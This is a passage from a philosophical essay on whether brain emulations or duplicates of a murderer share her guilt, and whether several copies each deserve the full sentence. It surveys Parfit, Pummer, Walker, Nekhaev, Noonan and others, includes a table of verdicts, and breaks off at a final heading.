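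Philosophers have spent most effort on the second premise, but the first is weaker. It has some appeal from the prisoner's side. If only a chain of memories and some surviving tissue connect a woman of fifty to a killing she did at thirty, that may seem too little to justify taking twenty years of her life. But the identity rule requires only that the offender and the prisoner be the same person, while Parfit's premise also requires that their being the same person consist in some further fact, beyond such memories and tissue. Courts convict people on fingerprints and have never looked for a further fact, and it is not obvious why a judge who learned that there wasn't one should think the old convictions unsafe.

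Pummer knows of nobody, including Parfit, who has stopped believing in desert because of this argument. He thinks that people who believe in desert, and who also think that identity consists only in ordinary facts, reject the first premise. That doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean they are more confident that murderers deserve punishment than that the premise is true, which is reasonable for most people.

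### What might replace identity

David Shoemaker offers an answer to the question Pummer leaves open. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, Shoemaker (2007) suggested that moral responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future may each relate to identity differently, so a finding about one need not hold for the others. His 2012 article *Responsibility without Identity* discusses the platitude that people are responsible only for their own actions. This differs from the identity rule if owning an act depends, as Shoemaker proposes, on whether the concerns behind it are still in place. Dana killed out of a grudge, so on this view the emulation owns the killing if it still has the grudge.

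But the innocent twin who stayed at home would have a grudge exactly like Dana's. To own the killing, the emulation must have the very grudge that led to it. Whether it has that grudge or only a new one just like it is the original dispute about Dana again, applied to a part of her mind. Shoemaker's supporter could say that a grudge remains the same grudge if a reliable causal process carries it forward, as when the brain replaces its proteins. That would exclude the twin, but it would also bring back the disagreement about whether the process has to run through a living brain.

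Eric Wiland's *Personal Identity and Quasi-Responsibility* (2000) starts from the observation that we don't seem to hold people responsible for what others do, or at least not in the same way. His term "quasi-responsibility" works much like quasi-memory. Someone is quasi-responsible for a murder if the blame and punishment for it fall on them, whoever did the killing. Usually this is because they did it, but Wiland thinks we can imagine a person whom others blame, curse and punish for a murder although he killed nobody. Using this term, a prosecutor can say without contradiction that the emulation should answer for Dana's crime, but still needs to give a reason why it should.

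### Treating your past self as somebody else

In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo draws on the ways we already hold people responsible for what others do. He asks what would follow if no agent lasted longer than a few seconds. A person would then be a series of agents, each taking over from the last, as American administrations do. None of them would be directly to blame for anything that happened a minute ago. Sebo argues that we could still hold them responsible for most of the past, in several weaker senses.

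A person can be complicit in a crime that someone else carried out. The members of a team of assassins are all complicit in the killing, even if one of them only drove the car, because they shared an intention and acted on it. They can share that intention while acting at different times and without being fully aware of it. A person can also be open to criticism for their character. Suppose you and your identical twin each drive home drunk one night, and your twin hits and kills a child. You did not cause the death, but your family may fairly question your character because you drove drunk too. People can also be liable for things they had no part in. Someone who inherits a fortune and then learns it came from drug dealing should give it back or give it to the victims.

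Sebo tests the idea on two unfaithful husbands. One has been half-consciously looking for an affair for months, finds one, lies about it and would do it again. The other has an affair on his first trip to Las Vegas, discovers a side of himself he didn't know about, and comes home and confesses. Neither man can excuse himself simply by saying that somebody else did it. But the first man's present self shares the intention behind the affair and is complicit in it, while the second man's present self is only open to criticism and liable for it. Sebo thinks this matches how people talk when they say "I was not myself".

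He doesn't discuss emulations, but his argument extends easily to them because, on his assumption, Dana's own later selves are as distinct from the killer as her emulation is. If she planned the murder for months and intended the scan as her escape, an emulation that wakes up and keeps quiet is complicit because it is carrying out its part of the plan. If she killed in a rage that appalled her afterwards, the emulation resembles the man back from Las Vegas. People may criticise its temper, and if it has inherited her money, it may owe some to the victim's family.

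That division of cases is sensible, but it is not enough for a murder conviction. Complicity, as Sebo uses it, makes people responsible at least for their own contribution, and the emulation's contribution is to the cover-up. The division would also make Dana herself, a week after killing in a rage, only open to criticism and liable, which hardly anyone would accept. Sebo adds that we sometimes harm the innocent because we can't punish the guilty without doing so, as when a wife leaves her husband and also hurts the children. That could justify locking up a person whose guilty side may return. But if the guilty agent ceased to exist on the scanning table, imprisoning the emulation does not punish the guilty at all.

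### Punishing it for what it would have done

Two proposals published in Russian in 2023 are meant to justify fully convicting an imagined duplicate of Hitler on trial at Nuremberg, even though the duplicate is a different person.

One of them concedes that the duplicate is innocent in the usual sense, but argues that it should be punished anyway if nobody could reasonably doubt that it would have done the same in the offender's place. Nobody can be that certain about an ordinary person. You are neither Dana nor a copy of her, so you might have walked away in her exact circumstances. The author thinks there is no reasonable doubt about an exact copy, so the condition is supposed to apply only to duplicates.

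The supporting argument is about luck. Two people want the same man dead and set off at the same time to kill him. One car breaks down, and the driver of the other commits the murder. If the other car had broken down instead, they would have swapped roles. The author argues that who deserves punishment should not depend on which car breaks down, and concludes that the court should punish both.

Most people will agree that the driver who broke down deserves some punishment. But that driver acted by setting out to kill a man, and many legal systems would treat this as an attempt if it went far enough, whereas the emulation has attempted nothing. To support the proposal, the example would need a second person who stayed at home but would have set out if things had been different. In that version, the intuition that both people deserve punishment mostly goes away.

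The condition is also too broad. Dana's molecule-for-molecule twin meets it as well as any emulation does. So does the emulation in case D, if the scan took place the evening before the murder and nothing important happened to her in between. And if luck should make no difference, it is unclear why a murder is needed at all. An emulation that would certainly have killed in some situation that never arose is no better than one whose original happened to meet that situation. The author leaves punishment before any crime to another article as a separate question, but the argument from luck raises it directly.

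Because the emulation is software, someone could run the experiment by putting fresh copies of it into a simulation of the fatal evening. If Dana had hesitated, some copies might put the gun down, which would create reasonable doubt about all of them. A cold-blooded killer's emulation would then be convicted and a wavering killer's acquitted, although both originals committed murder. The experiment tests how firmly murderous someone's character is, which might help a parole board, but desert depends on what was done.

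### Guilt passed on as if by an agent

The other 2023 proposal holds that the duplicate really is guilty. It is modelled on agency law, under which the consequences of an agent's acts fall on the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. If you hire someone to kill your neighbour, you are guilty of the murder even though someone else did the killing, so a person can be guilty of a crime that another person carried out. The original would be the agent, and the duplicate would be the principal whose interests the original served.

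The author splits responsibility into four questions, which can have different answers: who did it, who deserves blame, who should be punished and who must repair the damage. If a gardener poisons the neighbour's goat with his employer's silent consent, the gardener did it and both deserve blame, but the author holds that the employer should be punished and repair the damage. In case B, this scheme would make Dana the one who did it, but she and the emulation would both deserve blame and punishment, and neither's guilt would reduce the other's.

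The obvious difficulty is that the emulation did not exist when Dana fired the gun, so it could not have appointed her as its agent, instructed her or kept silent while she acted. The author replies that agency law doesn't always require control or permission. A principal may have to answer for an unauthorised act if the principal's own behaviour gave the agent reason to think it was allowed. But that exception requires the principal to have done something, and the emulation had done nothing.

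The remaining claim, that the crime served the emulation's interests, can't be enough to make it deserve punishment, even though the victim is dead, as the emulation would wish, and the emulation is free. If a man you have never heard of kills your business rival because he admires you and wants to serve your interests, you are not a murderer, even though you benefit. Someone who hires a killer is guilty because of the hiring, not because they benefit from the killing.

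The author considers two further objections. The first is that nobody can be guilty of what they had no chance to prevent. The author replies that it makes no difference whether the duplicate was absent because it didn't exist yet or because it was trapped in a disused mine. But a man trapped in a mine is innocent too, unless he ordered the crime before he was trapped. The second objection is that agents can pass on their acts but not their intentions. If your estate agent likes red houses and buys you one, you have bought a red house, but you never intended to buy a red one. The author answers that a perfect duplicate has the same guilty mind as the original, so there is nothing to pass on. This helps with the mental part of the crime, but it relies entirely on likeness, which was not enough to convict the twin.

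Neither proposal gives a court a good reason to convict. Pummer's argument is stronger, because it requires only that an emulation that would be guilty if it existed alone should not escape guilt because others exist too. A prosecutor who can't show that the emulation in case A is Dana still does best with Shoemaker's account of ownership, provided that a copy of the grudge counts as the same grudge that motivated the killing.

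### Can guilt wear off?

If desert depends on ties of character and memory, it should weaken as those ties do. Parfit, for example, imagined a ninety-year-old Nobel laureate who confesses that at twenty he seriously injured a policeman in a drunken brawl, and suggested that the man may no longer deserve punishment for it.

Khoury and Matheson give the fullest argument in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*. They grant that a person remains the same person through any amount of gradual change, but deny that he therefore remains blameworthy. Their example is Leon, who at thirty massacres the natives of an island and then drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries. He changes slowly, as everyone does, and by 530 he has the character of a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes behind it. He is still Leon on both the biological and the psychological accounts of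 personal identity. Khoury and Matheson contend that he is no longer blameworthy, because blaming someone attributes a flaw to them and Leon no longer has the flaw. On their view, blameworthiness diminishes as the distinctive links to the earlier self disappear, though they don't say at what rate. He may still owe compensation if he has benefited from the crime.

In *Still Guilty*, Randolph Clarke replies that Leon does have a flaw, and always will, because he has committed mass murder. Clarke also points out that the dead have no attitudes, so if blame required present bad attitudes, nobody could fittingly blame Hitler now. Khoury and Matheson allow only that Hitler as he was in 1945 is blameworthy. Clarke finds that inadequate, and it does seem a strained account of what people are doing when they blame Hitler.

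*Blameworthiness Is Terminable* (Matheson 2024) uses a milder example, in which a thief apologises, pays her victim back, reforms and is forgiven. Matheson thinks she is at least less blameworthy than before, and perhaps not blameworthy at all. Clarke replies in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* that "I was guilty of that offence, but I am no longer guilty of it" cannot be true, and that somebody other than the victim might still fittingly hold the theft against her. But Clarke separates blame from punishment, so a person who has served her sentence may owe nothing more and still be guilty. In a doctoral dissertation, Fazeli takes a middle position, that blameworthiness can end once wrongdoers have received the harm they deserve, but otherwise outlasts their death.

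Suppose the police find Dana's emulation after it has been running for forty years. It has made new friends, lost interest in the grudge and forgotten most of that evening. On Khoury and Matheson's view, it is much less blameworthy than it was at the start, and the same would be true of Dana if she had lived through the same forty years. On Clarke's view, if the emulation is Dana, it is as guilty as ever, and it has not served a sentence for the crime. Fazeli's view supports the same conclusion. If the emulation is not Dana, the guilt may have stayed with the dead woman, and no one living needs to bear it.

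A prosecutor who relies on psychological ties instead of identity can't easily resist the argument that the emulation deserves less punishment as those ties weaken. Identity either holds or it doesn't, so it could have supported full guilt for as long as the emulation ran. Ties of memory and character come in degrees, so if she uses them to connect the emulation to the murder, she has to explain why it is still just as guilty now that most of them are gone.

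The reduction in punishment would depend on how much the emulation had experienced, not on how much time had passed. An emulation stored as a file for the forty years would still hold its grudge when it was restarted, and would deserve as much punishment as it did on the first day. One that ran at ten times normal speed could undergo forty years of change in four years.

Clarke objects that if losing the relevant attitudes ends blame, a serial rapist could escape it by taking a pill that he knows will turn him into a serial murderer who scrupulously respects other people's sexual wishes. Khoury and Matheson reply that nobody can drop beliefs and desires at will, so escaping blame takes deep psychological change. That is a fair reply for a human being, but the objection is harder to answer for an emulation, because its operator might be able to make the change in an afternoon.

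## If there are several copies, is each of them guilty?

Pummer's argument only partly supports prosecuting E1 and E2, the two emulations in case C, because it is about whether a second copy can clear one that would otherwise be guilty. The philosopher Mark Walker argues for the stronger claim that a copy made after the crime really is the offender. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (Walker 2020) covers uploads as well as molecule-for-molecule copies, and its test case is a duplicate of Adolf Hitler.

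### The second Hitler on trial

In Walker's thought experiment, Nazi scientists use an alien machine to make an exact duplicate of Hitler after he has committed his crimes. Both exist for a while, until the original kills himself and the duplicate goes on trial at Nuremberg for crimes against humanity. The defence argues as follows:

1. A court may punish someone for a crime only if they are guilty of it.
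2. Someone is guilty of a crime only if they are responsible for it.
3. Someone is responsible for a crime only if they actually committed it.
4. So a court may punish someone for a crime only if they actually committed it.
5. The duplicate did not commit these crimes.
6. So the court may not punish the duplicate.

The defence supports step 5 by adding that the two Hitlers are not numerically identical and that only the first committed the crimes. Walker attacks only step 5. His prosecutor also warns that an acquittal would encourage crime, but that effect could not make the duplicate guilty.

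The weak point in the defence is the claim that only one of the two Hitlers committed the crimes. Nobody disputes that only one body gave the orders. But the defence also requires that the two later men could not both have given them, and two philosophical theories allow that they could. David Lewis thought that two people could have been sharing the body, and Walker thinks that one person can have two bodies.

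Many philosophers who base identity on psychological continuity would side with the defence, because their uniqueness (or "no-branching") condition fails once there is a second copy. Walker thinks there are good moral reasons to reject any theory that rules out fission, and his main example is criminal punishment. Taken strictly, the condition would also have cleared the first Hitler. Once the duplicate existed, two men were psychologically continuous with the man who had given the orders, so neither of them was that man. In case B, Dana could be guilty of murder before a harmless scan and innocent after it, even though she kept the same body.

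The obvious repair is to say that only the better candidate is the original person. Dana has kept her brain and body, so she is Dana and the emulation is not. But the better candidate may die first. Nekhaev (2023), in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, discusses a theory of this kind, on which a duplicate of Hitler becomes a proper target for punishment only when the first Hitler kills himself. Nekhaev finds this puzzling, because nothing about the duplicate changes at that moment. Likewise, if Dana died in prison, her emulation would become a murderer even though nothing about it had changed.

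A defender of this view could choose between the candidates once, at the time of the scan, so that a candidate rejected then could not qualify later. That solves the heart attack case but not case C, where neither emulation is the better candidate and so no one counts as the murderer.

### Two people in one body

Lewis could say that two people shared Dana's body because he thought of a person as a long series of stages. A stage may last only a moment, but while it lasts it walks, talks and thinks. If Dana divides, two series share their early stages and separate later. The stage that fired the gun belongs to both series, so both people fired it, as step 3 requires.

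Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, calls this the multiple occupancy view and derives it from a principle implicit in the work of the philosopher Bernard Williams. Roughly, whether a later person is the same as an earlier one can depend only on facts about those two, not on whether a third person exists. Suppose E1 would have been the murderer if it had been the only emulation. By this principle, E1 is still a murderer when E2 also exists, and the same is true of E2. But E1 and E2 are two people, so there must have been two murderers in the room. Williams's principle resembles Pummer's Irrelevance of Others but is stronger, because it concerns who someone is and not only what they deserve.

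According to Nekhaev, Walker treats Lewis's view as a serious rival to his own, but objects that it makes it hard in practice to count how many people are in one place. Suppose the police arrest Dana before anyone scans her, and the indictment names one woman. Ten years later, a laboratory scans her non-destructively and runs the file nine times. On Lewis's view, this means that ten people were in her body on the night of the murder. Nobody can know how many people committed the murder until it is certain that nobody will make another copy.

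The idea that several people shared one body at the time of the killing is metaphysically odd, but it does not make any conviction unsafe. Where two roads share a stretch, a pedestrian who crosses there has, for practical purposes, crossed one road. A court could likewise count one killer per body at the time of the killing, and count again at trial if there are more bodies by then.

Nekhaev has a more serious objection. Lewis's answer works if the two people shared an earlier stage, as they might when an amoeba divides, an embryo splits into identical twins, or surgeons put the halves of one brain into two bodies. In each case, both successors grow out of the original. Nekhaev thinks copying is different. He compares Walker's duplicate with an exact copy of Hitler that forms by chance from the molecules of a tree struck by lightning. That copy's history begins with the lightning. If the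 duplicate's history likewise begins at the machine, it shares no stage with the man who gave the orders, and Lewis's view offers no reason to convict it.

Whether this is right depends on what joins stages into one person. Noonan points out in *Personal Identity and Morality* that someone who believes in stages can regard psychological continuity as crucial or as irrelevant. If the stages have to belong to one living brain, then Nekhaev's objection succeeds, only Dana is guilty in case B, and nobody who is still running is guilty in case C. If psychological continuity is enough, and a scan can carry it, then Dana's stages before the scan are also part of her emulation's history. Lewis's view doesn't settle whether a scanner can carry a person forward, so a court would have to answer that question before it could use the view to reach a verdict.

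Lightning is also a poor comparison for a scanner, because it would have produced the same creature even if Hitler had been a peaceful painter. Dana's emulation has a grudge because she had one, and if she had forgiven her victim before the scan, the emulation would have woken without it. A defender of Lewis can require this kind of dependence, which excludes the creature from the tree but not the emulation.

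### Would the shared body spoil the rest of ethics?

The philosopher Jacob Ross argued in 2014 that Lewis's view, which implies that both emulations are guilty, also has absurd implications about what it is rational to want for yourself. Noonan has replied. Their dispute bears on guilt only indirectly, since the view would be less attractive overall if Ross is right.

Ross imagines a man, Clive, who has known nothing but torture and must choose between two operations. In one, surgeons keep the left half of his brain and replace the right, and the man who wakes up suffers ten more years of torture. In the other, they divide him into Lefty, who suffers ten years, and Righty, who suffers nine. Clive has no good reason to prefer the division, since it only adds a second victim. Noonan thinks a supporter of Lewis can easily agree, because everyone there at the start survives and is tortured either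 way.

Ross then adds a coin toss, which determines which half of the brain the surgeons keep in the first operation and whether Lefty or Righty gets the shorter term in the division. Lefty and Righty now each have an even chance of nine years or ten, so Ross calculates that Clive can expect nine and a half years if he divides and ten if he does not. Ross argues that, on Lewis's view, self-interest now favours the division, although the only real difference between the operations is still an extra victim.

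Noonan replies that nobody can expect nine and a half years. If the division is going to happen, two people are already sitting in Clive's chair, and neither can use "I" to think about himself alone. They can think only about "us", and they know that one of them will get ten years and the other nine. Neither can ask before the operation, "Which of them will I be?"

In a second argument, Ross uses five claims about such operations and tries to show that denying any of them leads to a result that conflicts with ordinary ethics. The fourth implies that Lefty would not have existed if the surgeons had kept only the right half. Noonan denies this claim. He says that on Lewis's view there would have been a single man, the equivalent of both Lefty and Righty. If this man would have faced ten years of torture, and Lefty faces only nine after a division, then Lefty has a selfish reason to be glad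 of the division. Ross thinks nobody should count that reason in the division's favour, because all the division did was add nine years of torture to the world. Noonan answers that Lefty is not God, and can reasonably prefer his own nine years to the ten he would otherwise have had.

Noonan seems right on both points. A prisoner can be glad of something that made the world worse, and this shows nothing strange about who the prisoner is. But the reply to the coin toss raises a problem for a criminal court. Murder requires intent, and E1's lawyer could say that before the scan E1 never had a thought about itself alone, so it cannot have intended that it should kill anyone. The prosecutor's best answer is that Dana's intention was about the victim. A killer can want a particular man dead and shoot him without distinguishing herself from somebody else who shares her body.

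Noonan himself raises a different worry about Lewis's stages. If each stage thinks and feels, then today's stretch of a prisoner's life is a thinking thing that suffers in prison, though it did not exist when the crime took place. Eric Olson and the philosopher Mark Johnston have raised the same objection using everyday cases. On this view, a child doing homework contains a shorter-lived being that will do the work but never enjoy the education. Noonan finds the same concern in Locke, who trusted God not to make one thinking substance suffer for what another had done.

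The worry applies to any prisoner, so the emulation can't use it as a special defence. If the worry is sound, the court should release Dana too. A supporter of shared bodies can also try to explain them without stages. Noonan notes that the philosopher Denis Robinson tried this. It helps only if the alternative doesn't also contain short-lived thinkers.

Noonan concludes that a theory of identity that fits ordinary morality must meet three conditions. It must not imply that there are extra beings that suffer, it must make psychology relevant to identity, and it must make identity depend only on the two individuals concerned. He thinks the theories of Lewis, Olson and Sydney Shoemaker each fail at least one of these conditions. He does not discuss Walker's theory there, but it arguably meets all three.

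### The person as a pattern

Walker's theory uses a distinction between types and tokens that goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A type is a pattern, such as a novel, and a token is one concrete instance of it, such as a printed copy. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, first applied the distinction to people considering being scanned.

Walker imagines aliens who offer you an unknown Shakespeare play, either in Shakespeare's handwriting or in a copy made by an assistant. Most people would take the manuscript. But if the manuscript has lost its last two pages and the copy is complete, the copy may be the better choice, because the play matters more than the handwriting. The aliens then tell you that tonight you will have a stroke that will destroy many of your memories and dull your mind. They can make an exact replica of you with healthy arteries, but only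 one of the two bodies may survive. Walker reports that most people he informally asked would rather the replica survived. In another informal survey, however, most people were unwilling to use a machine that destroyed them on Earth and rebuilt them on Mars just to save some travel time.

In another story, people discover that aliens have been replacing everybody's body with an exact replica every night, to protect them from lethal radiation. Walker thinks most of us would conclude that we had lived for years in many bodies, not that we had been born last night. The example can be extended to punishment, since no court would release prisoners because their bodies had been replaced overnight.

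These stories support the idea that replacing a body need not end a person's life or a prisoner's sentence, but they don't show that two copies can both be the same person. In the stroke case the aliens allow only one survivor, and in the case of the nightly replacements each old body disappears. In 2011 Walker concluded that uploading loses the token but saves the type, that both matter, and that a person may reasonably think saving the type is worth losing the token. That is advice about whether to upload, and it leaves open whether a token that had no part in a crime should suffer for it.

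In the 2020 paper, Walker takes this further step by proposing that a person is like a novel. Two printed copies of *The Great Gatsby* are two books and one novel, and nobody thinks that this breaks the laws of logic. On his view, the two Hitlers are different tokens, as the defence says, but they are tokens of one person, and that person committed the crimes. Step 5 of the defence argument is therefore false. The same reasoning would apply to E1 and E2, and to Dana and her emulation in case B. Walker does not think the change from a brain to a computer matters. He argued in 2011 that anyone who could survive a move to another human body could also survive a move to a computer, provided that computers can be conscious.

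Noonan's conditions are less of a problem for Walker than for Lewis. Whether E1 is a token of Dana depends only on E1 and Dana, not on E2. Psychology clearly matters on his view. Walker does add an extra entity, Dana the type, but a type is a pattern and cannot feel pain, so he adds no innocent sufferer.

### Can a pattern be guilty?

A pattern may not be able to commit a murder. Nekhaev objects that a pattern is an abstract object, which has no location in space or time and causes nothing, so it is strange to hold it responsible for a war. He considers two ways in which the pattern's guilt might pass to the duplicate, and rejects both.

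If guilt were part of the pattern, any token of Hitler would be responsible for crimes against humanity simply by being a token of Hitler, even if those crimes had never taken place. Hitler might have died in the First World War or succeeded as a painter, and he would still have been Hitler. Nekhaev finds it wildly implausible that he would have been guilty even then, and Walker does not need to claim it.

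Perhaps the pattern acquires guilt when one token commits a crime, and then passes it on to the others. Nekhaev compares this to a magic lift that carries guilt from one token up to a Platonic heaven and back down to another. Normally, we say that a type has a feature acquired by its tokens only if all of them have it. The pattern would then be guilty only if the duplicate were guilty, which is what the court has to decide. Nekhaev allows some exceptions. For example, we say that man first walked on the Moon in July 1969, because Neil Armstrong did, but other people can't take credit for the landing just because they are human too.

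Walker could reply that the Moon example uses the wrong type. "Human" is a kind that includes billions of different people, while "Dana" is supposed to be a single person, and people get credit for what they have done. This reply is partly fair, but it assumes that Dana's tokens are one person, which Nekhaev denies.

A better reply would be that types never need to do anything by themselves. A song can become popular, and a novel can libel someone, only because particular performances and copies reach people. If a novel is libellous, a court may stop the sale of every copy, including those printed after the judgment, without having to explain how the libel passed from the earlier copies to the novel and then to the later ones. So it isn't mysterious that a later copy shares a fault with an earlier one. However, the court doesn't punish the books; it makes the author pay, and the author is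 not a pattern. The analogy shows how a token could have a dangerous feature because of its type, which is enough to justify incapacitation but not deserved punishment.

Nekhaev also challenges Walker to explain why some copies should inherit guilt and others not. The duplicate from the lightning matches the pattern as well as any other, yet Nekhaev supposes that Walker would acquit it because it has no causal connection with the crimes. Walker himself appeals to causal history when he excuses the duplicate from a petty offence that the first Hitler commits after the copying. Nekhaev concludes that the causal relations between the tokens alone determine which copies are guilty. A court that has to trace who was copied from whom, and when, therefore doesn't need to consider the type.

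That goes slightly too far, because causal descent alone would not be enough. Dana's daughter is causally descended from her, and so, more loosely, is a pupil who has picked up her opinions, but neither is guilty of the murder. The type can explain why, because neither has Dana's memories and character. Walker could therefore require both a matching pattern and descent from the token that committed the crime. E1 and E2 meet both requirements, unlike the daughter, who lacks the pattern, and the creature from the tree, which lacks the descent.

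The theory also has difficulty explaining how a person can change over time if a person is a pattern, since patterns don't change. *Punish no clone* (Kochnev, 2023), a commentary on the Russian translation of Walker's paper, discusses this problem for both artworks and people. Nekhaev illustrates it with *The Great Gatsby*. Suppose that F. Scott Fitzgerald owns the only copy and I photocopy it. He then revises his copy, and you photocopy mine. If his changes mean that our two copies are no longer copies of *The Great Gatsby*, then tokens belong to a type only while they remain exactly alike. By that standard, E1 and E2 would stop being the same person as soon as they read different newspapers, and Dana would stop being the murderer by the following morning. If the changes don't matter, each copy can have its own history and still be *The Great Gatsby*. But then, Nekhaev argues, the type gives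 a copy only the trivial property of being a copy of *The Great Gatsby*, so it can't make a copy guilty.

Another advocate of the type view, in a discussion on the Carboncopies website, accepts that identical copies come to represent different types once their states diverge. That writer treats a person's identity as something like a label that can apply to a whole succession of patterns. Dana keeps her label as she changes from day to day, but it remains disputed whether branching gives one copy a better claim to it than another. This deals with the newspaper example, but a court would still need grounds for deciding which copies have the label.

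The natural grounds are that each later pattern developed from an earlier one, with enough memory and character surviving at every step. Walker could say this too, and compare Dana at fifty to the second edition of a book. But a loosely defined pattern that develops from earlier ones in small steps is very close to psychological continuity, which was already part of the standard theory. Mertsalov's *In defence of the standard psychological theory* (2023) argues that Walker's approach is untenable and that the standard theory has all the concepts needed for branching cases. In Mertsalov's broad sense of "the same person", which allows branching, each emulation in case C is the same person as Dana. If continuity is what matters for responsibility, both emulations can be responsible without an abstract object connecting them.

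Mertsalov seems to have the stronger argument, because Walker could pick out the guilty copies without appealing to types. Walker's theory still has one advantage in court, since he can tell the judge that the very person who committed the murder is in the dock, while Mertsalov has to persuade the judge that "the same person" need not mean numerical identity. But a sceptical judge might not be convinced by Walker either, because a token of the pattern, not the pattern itself, will spend twenty years in prison.

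Kochnev prefers a solution based on Parfit's ideas, but these can support opposite verdicts. Parfit claims that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. A prosecutor can argue that the same is true of guilt, and hold each emulation responsible in case C, and both Dana and her emulation in case B. The defence can accept Parfit's claim about survival and reply that deserving punishment still requires being identical to the offender. A court that agreed with Parfit about survival would still have to decide whether guilt depends on identity or continuity.

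The table gives the verdicts for a court that uses each account to decide who committed the murder.

| Account | Dana in case B | Her emulation in case B | E1 and E2 in case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity with a strict no-branching condition | Innocent | Innocent | Both innocent |
| The better candidate is the offender | Guilty | Innocent, at least while Dana lives | Both innocent |
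| Shared stages, joined only by a living brain | Guilty | Innocent | Both innocent |
| Shared stages, joined by a scan as well | Guilty | Guilty | Both guilty |
| The person as a type, with descent from the killer | Guilty | Guilty | Both guilty |
| Psychological continuity, even if it branches | Guilty | Guilty | Both guilty |

The first two rows are the only ones in which a defendant's guilt can depend on whether somebody else exists. A judge who agrees with Pummer that this cannot matter has to choose among the other four. Those rows differ over whether a person can survive as an emulation made from a scan, which is already disputed when there is only one emulation.

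## Does each guilty copy deserve the full sentence?

Suppose a court finds E1 and E2, the two emulations in case C, both guilty of the murder, which carries a twenty-year sentence. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked whether two people who result from the division of a criminal with a twenty-year sentence should each serve twenty years, or only ten. He had just quoted David Wiggins's remark that "a malefactor could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission", and he agreed with it. But his later discussion of desert doesn't return to how long each should serve.

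Parfit's remarks there favour twenty. He compares a criminal's later self to a sane accomplice. An accomplice deserves punishment according to the degree of complicity, and a later self according to how closely its psychology is connected to the criminal's. When E1 wakes up, its psychology is as closely connected to Dana's as her own would have been the next morning, and running E2 doesn't weaken that connection. Accomplices don't divide a sentence between them either. The comparison is imperfect, though, because two accomplices have each done something wrong, whereas here there was only one wrongful act, Dana's single shot.

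### Three claims that conflict

Pummer turns Parfit's question into an argument against desert itself. He combines desert with two principles of his own. Under Irrelevance of Others, another person's mere existence cannot change what someone deserves, and under Irrelevance of Division, the total punishment deserved cannot increase merely because a person divides. Many people would accept each of these three claims on its own.

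Applied to case C, his argument goes like this:

1. Dana deserves twenty years for the murder.
2. If the operator had run only E1, E1 would have deserved those twenty years.
3. The operator also runs E2, but E2's existence cannot change what E1 deserves, so E1 still deserves twenty years.
4. By the same reasoning, E2 deserves twenty years.
5. Together they deserve forty years.
6. The total was twenty years before the division, so division alone has increased it.

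The conclusion contradicts Irrelevance of Division. An animalist can reject step 2, but anyone who accepts it has to give up one of the three claims.

It doesn't help to say that E1 is Dana when it runs alone but somebody else when E2 is also running, because Pummer words the exact version of Irrelevance of Others to block this reply. On that version, someone who deserves a certain punishment because of their relation to some process deserves it in any situation where that relation is intrinsically the same, whoever they are identical to.

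Lewis's view that two people shared Dana's body before the copying doesn't seem to solve the problem. On that view, forty years would have been due from the night of the murder, so the copying would have added nothing. But the amount due that night would still depend on whether Dana was later copied, so Pummer seems right that the same issues would arise in a different form.

Counting people in this way also causes problems outside criminal law. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan imagine six diners who want to divide a pie so as to produce the most happiness. One of them is due to be split into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people already share that diner's body, so the diner asks for the whole pie. The other five would lose a total of 160 units of enjoyment, but the hundred would gain 3,100. If courts counted punishment in the same way, each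 year Dana served before being copied a hundredfold would count as a hundred years, and a court would do best to punish her before the copying. Briggs and Nolan suggest that people who want to maximise well-being could measure it in momentary stages of people instead of whole people. A year Dana served before the copying would then count as one year, but if E1 and E2 each served twenty years afterwards, the total would still be forty.

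### Ten years each

The obvious compromise is to divide the sentence. Under what Pummer calls Divided Desert, each product of a division deserves an equal fraction of what the original deserved. This keeps the total at twenty years but violates Irrelevance of Others, since E1 would deserve ten fewer years just because somebody ran a second copy. Pummer finds this implausible because he thinks luck can affect how much people suffer but not how much they deserve to suffer. Satan, for example, would deserve no less punishment if he found a bunker where nobody could punish him.

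That general claim about luck is too strong for criminal law. Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, points out that if two people shoot at their intended victims and only one hits, the one who hits deserves the greater punishment, although neither is more vicious. But luck in that example affects what the shooter has done, whereas E2's existence changes nothing about the murder or E1's connection to it. Pummer's objection to dividing the sentence therefore still holds if he relies on this narrower point.

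A defender of division might answer that E1's desert already depends on another person's existence, because E1 would deserve nothing if Dana had never lived. Pummer replies that E1 deserves punishment because Dana killed someone and E1 is her continuer, not merely because Dana existed. E1 has no such connection to E2.

The compromise also becomes awkward if the number of copies changes. If an operator deletes E2 in the fifth year, E1 must either serve the full twenty years as the only remaining copy or keep a sentence that was reduced because of a copy that no longer exists. If the police find a third copy in the ninth year, E1 and E2 have each served more than a third of the sentence and may be entitled to compensation. A court could avoid this by fixing the fractions on the day of the copying, but they would still be wrong if a copy had been hidden.

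Dividing works better for debts than for punishment. Pummer suggests in a footnote that when a debtor divides into several people, each might owe only a share of the debt. Luck can reduce a debt in ordinary life, since a creditor may forgive it or a stranger may pay it, so it isn't strange that the number of copies could reduce it too. This gives some support to Sandberg's proposal to divide possessions among the copies but not guilt. If Dana owes her victim's family compensation, E1 and E2 can each pay half, and the family will have received what it was owed. But E2's ten years in prison don't give E1 any of the punishment it deserves.

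One could also defend a shorter term by denying that desert is only about the individual. Hurka argues that criminal punishment has a comparative side as well as an individual one. It is unjust for two equally guilty people to receive different sentences, even if each sentence would be acceptable by itself. On this view, what E1 should receive depends partly on how E2 is treated, but not on E2's mere existence, and ten years each would be as equal as twenty years each. Once the comparison includes other murderers, it favours twenty. A man serving twenty years in the same prison for a similar murder, who never copied himself, could reasonably complain if E1 and E2 left after ten.

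Hurka's view allows courts some flexibility. He doubts that any crime deserves an exact number of years, months and days, and thinks there is at best a vague band of suitable sentences. If the band for Dana's murder ran from eighteen years to twenty-two, a court could give both emulations eighteen and stay within what each deserves. This flexibility would not justify giving them ten years each, let alone the much shorter sentences needed to divide the punishment among many copies.

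### Full sentences for everyone

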